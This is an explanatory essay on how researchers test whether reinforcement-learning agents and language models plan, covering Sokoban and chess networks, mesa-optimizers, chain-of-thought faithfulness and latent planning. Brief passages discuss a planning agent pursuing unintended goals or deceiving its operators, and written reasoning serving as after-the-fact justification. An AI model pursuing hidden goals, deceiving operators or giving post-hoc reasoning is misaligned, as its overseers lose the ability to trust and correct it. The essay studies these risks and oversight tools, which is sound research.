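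In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the paper by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the AI agents recovered 75.8% of them without internet access. They were better at finding the plan representations than at changing them, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. This is not a fully independent replication, because the original paper may have been in the language models' training data and Chung is an author of both studies. However, simpler systems built on the same kinds of language models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

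Researchers have begun to apply the approach to language-model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that reads an agent's whole plan from its activations before and after the agent reasons in text. It predicts all the actions at once, because a decoder that predicted them in order could infer later actions from earlier ones and do some of the planning itself.

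### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer, which processes the 64 squares in parallel and uses units called attention heads to pass information between them. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player follows up the first move with a third.

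Three results suggest that the network takes the third move into account when it chooses the first:

- Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly different position. Doing this at the square where the third move would end reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would on average take it only to about 37%.
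- One attention head often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move ends. Blocking this single connection had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles.
- A simple probe identified the square where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these results to the fifth move and, more weakly, to the seventh. The effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines of play, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Disrupting the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other.

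Unlike the DRC, however, Leela's network is not a model-free agent, because it learned by imitating the results of tree searches that used the exact rules of chess. It shows that a network can look ahead without an external search, but not that trial and error with rewards would produce this ability.

Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would choose after each of its layers. In many puzzles, including some with a forced checkmate, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. In 8,648 such positions, they found the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The later layers seemed to override the result of this look-ahead in favour of safer-looking moves. When they reduced the weight the network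 gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these positions, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the fault does not lie in what the network was trained to imitate. The network had found the winning line and represented it in a form that affected its output, but still chose another move.

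## When to say that a deep reinforcement-learning agent plans

Leela's network shows that even good evidence of look-ahead does not settle how an agent chooses. An argument from success alone needs even more evidence, because each of its steps must be supported separately. The steps go from an agent's success at long tasks to its having a world model, from the world model to planning, and from planning to a warning that the agent may find ways to pursue goals its designers never intended.

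### From long tasks to warnings

The length of a task is weak evidence of how far ahead an agent looks. A program that follows the right-hand wall can solve a maze with thousands of turns by reacting to one wall at a time. The recovery theorems do connect success with a model, but they apply only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals, and they show only that an outsider could compute the model.

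Having a model does not imply planning either. The Q-learner in the five rooms has a recoverable model but never looks ahead, and a Dyna agent has an explicit model that it does not use when it moves. To show that an agent plans when it acts, researchers need evidence that the consequences it predicts affect its choice of action.

Whether a planning agent is dangerous depends on what it can predict and what it is trying to achieve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to the red objects. The paper is mainly concerned with networks that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own, but a Q-network that gives high values to anything red would go to the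 same objects without searching. Planning makes the problem worse if it helps the agent find new routes to the wrong goal.

The Sokoban network plans how to push boxes, but it has no apparent way of representing its operators, so it could hardly plan to deceive them. An agent with a broader model might plan to deceive its operators. But evidence that an agent does not plan doesn't show that it is safe, as the Q-network with a preference for red objects illustrates.

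### Planning done in advance

An agent may also succeed because of planning that happened earlier. Suppose a planner works out the route through the five rooms and writes down "Left in room 1, go on in room 2". A simple program that follows this note reaches room 4 as reliably as the planner, and so does a Q-learner after enough practice. Only the planner plans when it moves. The note and the Q-learner's policy contain the same instructions, so no test of the instructions alone could show which came from a planner.

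Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a modern version of this arrangement in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and had it write a program that chooses actions. The source code contains the transition function and the rewards, so the coding agent could reason about what each action does. In most of the experiments, it could also run its program, see what went wrong and revise the program. The finished program ran without the language model. On benchmarks that included StarCraft battles and grid worlds, such programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. For some tasks, the coding agent wrote an effective program without any trial and error.

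A program written by a coding agent may only apply a list of rules, or it may search. Someone who only saw it run might conclude that it plans in either case, but reading the code would show which it does. If the environment changed in a way the rules did not cover, a program that only applies rules could not replan, but the coding agent could write a new one. Whether "the agent" plans therefore depends on whether the term includes the coding agent.

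Other policies look planned although no planning went into them at any stage. For example, the agent that behaves like a model-based learner in the two-step task learned its eight stored values entirely by trial and error.

### Four tests and their exceptions

Researchers have used four main kinds of evidence for planning. Each has exceptions in both directions.

| Evidence | Agent that could show it without planning when it acts | Agent that could plan without showing it |
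|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to a change without new trials | Dyna agent that had time to simulate moves | planner whose model is wrong about where doors lead |
| Chooses better with more time | agent that averages several blurred pictures | planner that has already finished its calculation |
| Considers an option, then discards it | network in which two stored values compete | planner that works backwards from its goal |
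| Acts on a plan that researchers have altered | program that follows a stored route | planner that recalculates its plan before every move |

Experimenters can rule out the Dyna agent by leaving no time for simulation between the change and the choice. They should also change the transitions as well as the rewards, because a successor representation can adjust to new rewards with a single multiplication. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can plan and still fail if its predictions are wrong. In the building where rooms 4 and 5 give equal rewards, an agent with wrong predictions about the doors planned its route and walked into the empty room.

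Extra time may help an agent for reasons unrelated to future actions. Suppose an agent has a blurred camera and can't immediately tell whether it is in room 1 or room 3. If it waits and averages ten pictures, it is more likely to look up the right Q-value and so choose better. A planner needs only a few calculations to cover the whole building, so it gains nothing from waiting longer. MuZero sometimes even scored lower when it searched for longer.

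A network that seems to reject an option may only be retrieving stored values slowly. Suppose the signal for Right reaches its full strength of 0.9 on the first tick, while the signal for Left rises from 0 on that tick to 4.5 on the second and 9 on the third. A probe would show the network switching from Right to Left, even though the network had not predicted any consequences. The switch is evidence of planning only if a predicted consequence caused it. Researchers can test this by hiding the obstacle that supposedly ruled out an option and checking whether the network then keeps that option. A network can also plan without ever considering a bad option. For example, if it searches backwards from room 4 through room 2 to room 1, it finds the route through Left without evaluating Right.

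Interventions on a plan show that the plan guides the agent, but not how the agent arrived at it, because a program that follows a stored route would also follow an altered one. Altering a prediction is more informative. If researchers make the planner's model predict that rooms 2 and 3 have swapped destinations, the planner goes Right. The route-following program has no such prediction to alter. The Sokoban network passed a test of this kind when researchers falsified its information about a wall and it planned a path straight through the wall.

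If an agent adjusts to new transitions without time for replay, and its choices also follow its predictions when researchers alter them, it would be hard to describe it as anything but a planner. If its choices don't follow the altered predictions, that is weaker evidence against planning, because the researchers may have altered the wrong activations or the agent may have recalculated its plan.

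### Search as the criterion

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that internally search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so, because its designer did the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on how well it performs.

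MuZero clearly qualifies, because its tree search compares predicted rewards and values. The Sokoban network is a harder case because its routes compete, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no value attached to each one. Bush and colleagues use a more permissive definition, which lets an agent predict and evaluate consequences by any method, so a network could plan by their definition without being an optimizer.

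Read literally, the definition of an optimizer also seems to include some agents that do not plan. The Q-learner compares the stored scores of Left and Right and picks the higher one, which is a very small search through possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues probably do not mean to count this, because they suggest that a DQN agent might become an optimizer by learning to run a tree search inside its network.

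They focus on search because they worry about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search makes an objective coherent. In a footnote, they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The search criterion is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about which networks will be dangerous.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes two tic-tac-toe players who make the same moves. One uses the rules to search through possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up each move in a table. Only the searching player seems goal-directed. The essay compares this difference with the one between model-based and model-free control, but leaves open whether the two are the same.

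The essay also quotes a behavioural criterion, under which an agent is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the searching player would adapt on its next move once given the new rule, while the table would be useless. One commenter prefers to treat goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum, and intermediate agents support this view. An agent with a successor representation, for instance, can adapt to new rewards but not to changes in layout, such as new doors. Internal search is one possible reason an agent would keep pursuing its goal in an unfamiliar situation, but the behavioural criterion tests directly whether it would, which is an advantage for judging risk.

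### Intent without foresight

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that intent does not require planning, so model-free agents could have intent even though they rarely plan. They start from R. A. Duff's legal definition, under which people intend an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning. They argue that in a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward could count as the want, and that the agent could count as having the belief because training made the action more likely when it tended to bring about the outcome. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, because a model-free agent does not know what its actions lead to.

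They also consider a test of failure, in which people intend an effect if they would see their action as a failure without it. For an agent with a value function, the test is whether the effect's absence would cause disappointment, meaning a negative prediction error. The Q-learner in the five rooms expects a reward of 10 when it goes on from room 2. If it receives nothing, its prediction error is −10. But if someone replaced room 4 with another room that also gave a reward of 10, there would be no error. By this test, the agent intends to get the reward, not to reach room 4.

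Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent has intent only when considered together with its training environment, and that someone other than the agent has to do the causal analysis. They hold that anyone who calls an end intended must also call the necessary means intended. By that rule, a system trained to keep users engaged would intend to change their preferences if its success depended on it. Whether algorithms can have intent matters because the law defines offences such as fraud partly by intent, and courts could not apply those laws to algorithms that had none.

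Intent in this sense is not evidence of foresight. Heyes and Dickinson count an action as intentional only if it depends on a belief about what it causes, and they would say the Q-learner has no such belief. Their view is compatible with this one because theirs concerns the agent's own predictions, while this one concerns the outcomes for which training selected an action.

### Are planners easier to predict?

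Planning may make an agent more capable, but it could also make the agent easier to oversee if people can read its plans. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this with four agents trained on Sokoban. MuZero and an agent called Thinker planned with explicit models. They used the DRC as an example of an implicit planner and IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent, as an example of an agent that does not plan. For each agent, they trained another network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

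Given only the current state and action, the predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time. Adding the future that MuZero's search had visited most raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, but the activations of the DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Since activations helped even for IMPALA, better prediction alone does not show that an agent has a plan. The activations may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

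Chung and colleagues then tried a method that needs no access to plans. They trained a separate model of the environment and predicted the actions of the DRC and IMPALA by running them inside it. With an accurate model, these predictions were better than those made for explicit planners from the planners' own plans. When the researchers made the models less accurate, the plan-based predictions usually lost less accuracy than the simulation-based ones. A planner follows its plan even if the plan rests on false predictions, but an agent inside a poor simulation may see boards unlike any from its training and behave differently.

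Explicit planners were therefore easier to predict mainly when an accurate simulation was unavailable. MuZero's plans were also unusually easy to read in this experiment, because the researchers had trained its model to predict the picture of the board as well as rewards and values. The original MuZero's plans would still show which actions it was considering, but not the predicted pictures of the board.

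### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The label "model-free" is even less informative for language models. These networks first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. Many are then trained with a policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probabilities of their outputs. One such method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and makes the more successful ones more likely. GRPO is model-free because it uses no transition function. But the network may already have learned from text what many actions lead to, which would give it a model. It can also write out its options and compare them before it answers, which may serve as search.

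In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) used small transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes to study what pretraining contributes. They pretrained the networks to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, which requires knowing what each move does. They then trained the networks on examples of optimal solutions, and finally with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each cube solved.

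Across 41 networks that differed only in their pretraining, those with a more accurate internal representation of the cube gained more from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for 2×2×2 cubes but only 0.35 for standard 3×3×3 cubes. These correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when the researchers left out the networks with the least accurate representations, some of which had learned too little to produce any successes for GRPO to reward. More pretraining may have improved more than the representation, so the correlations do not isolate the representation's effect. In related experiments, the researchers replaced a network's representation of one cube with its representation of another. Networks trained to predict the cube's state were more likely than others to choose a good move for the substituted cube, so they relied more on that representation.

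*Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that, without suitable preparation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not teach standard base models to plan. Such a model may learn to write text in the format of a plan while getting the content wrong.

### Does the written reasoning do the planning?

Written reasoning is a form of decision-time planning if the model uses it to compare actions and their consequences before it chooses. It could instead be a justification for a choice the model has already made. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models on yes-or-no questions. Before a model had written any reasoning, a linear probe could usually predict its final answer, with scores above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The scores were lower, between 0.69 and 0.88,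 for logic puzzles, the task where written reasoning improved the models' answers most.

A probe can succeed even if the model has not yet decided. For example, the planner in the five rooms always goes Left from room 1, so anyone can predict its choice before it starts to calculate. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. This flipped the models' answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. In one case, the model then supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In a model trained for reasoning, however, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

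Other results differ between models and tasks. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), before either of two reasoning models had written any reasoning, probes on its activations could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would use a tool. Altering these early activations also influenced the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent, and its probe predicted the decision well only at the end of the reasoning. The probe scored 0.976 there, but between 0.64 and 0.68 during the first three-quarters, which was no better than a prediction from the text alone. *Why2Speak* warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the written explanation, so the high score does not show that the explanation was the real reason for the decision.

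Even a model that reasons before every move may not act purely on a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal, as it would if it were planning with a subgoal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Plausibly, the agent has learned to associate keys with progress, and this association affects its moves alongside any planning it does.

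### Planning ahead inside the network

A language model may also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word from the activations is not enough to show this. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs without planning any of them. They require the network's representation of a future word to cause the network to produce that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the future word, which they call backward planning.

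Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate a word like "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably did so. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features where models had failed made "an" more likely.

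Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continued a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" controlled the final word and shaped the words before it. In the Qwen-3 models, they found mostly forward planning. Changing the representation of the rhyme could make the larger models end the line with the new rhyme, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better than the original words did.

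Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how misleading probes can be as evidence of planning. In large language models from three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced these activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines followed the substituted rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of poems). In the other models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the substitution had almost no effect. When producing the rhyme, those models used information from the earlier rhyming word itself, although the same information was present at the line break.

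How far ahead such representations reach depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that information about future tokens fell sharply with distance in a task that involved generating random samples. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that this information also faded with distance when small models generated sentences from a formal grammar, but persisted when they had to find a path.

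This is good evidence that some networks choose a word in advance, but weaker evidence of planning in the sense used here, which also requires predicting and assessing the consequences of possible actions. The results come from models much smaller than the strongest ones now in use, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with model size.

The results also leave open what reinforcement learning contributes. In pretraining, the model continues from the correct text even after predicting a wrong word, so poor planning does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its earlier choices. This is a hypothesis, although *ParaScopes* (2025) cites a finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how models represent future text.

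### What an auditor could do with an extracted model

An auditor who extracts a transition function from an agent could compare that function with the real environment to find where the agent's choices or values imply false predictions. This comparison can show where the agent is likely to fail, as it did in Lu and colleagues' maze. The auditor could also use the extracted function to plan for a harmful goal, to find out whether someone could repurpose the agent's values for that goal.

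If the auditor also had the agent's policy, they could simulate what the agent would do next, as Chung and colleagues did with a separately trained model. This might give enough warning to stop the agent. Chung and colleagues point out that false alarms would have drawbacks too, such as shutting down an agent that was about to behave safely.

A model extracted from an agent's values may omit anything that does not affect the agent's reward. Chung and colleagues painted one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the colour did not affect the agents' reward. The separately trained model did help, because its training included predicting the whole picture.

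This limitation matters most if the auditor uses the extracted model to control the agent. Ashton and Franklin describe a "shield", a component that blocks actions likely to break a rule and often relies on a model to identify them. Suppose rooms 4 and 5 both give a reward of 10, but people are working in room 5 and the agent must stay out. The agent's Q-values fit equally well with the real building, where room 3 leads to room 5, and with one where room 2 leads there instead. A shield using the wrong model would block the safe route and let the agent enter room 5. An independently trained model would not necessarily share the agent's blind spots.

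P-learning does not apply to most language-model agents, because they learn no Q-values. Even a perfect transition function for the grid mazes would show only where each move leads. To discover GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys, an auditor would still have to study how the agent chooses its moves.
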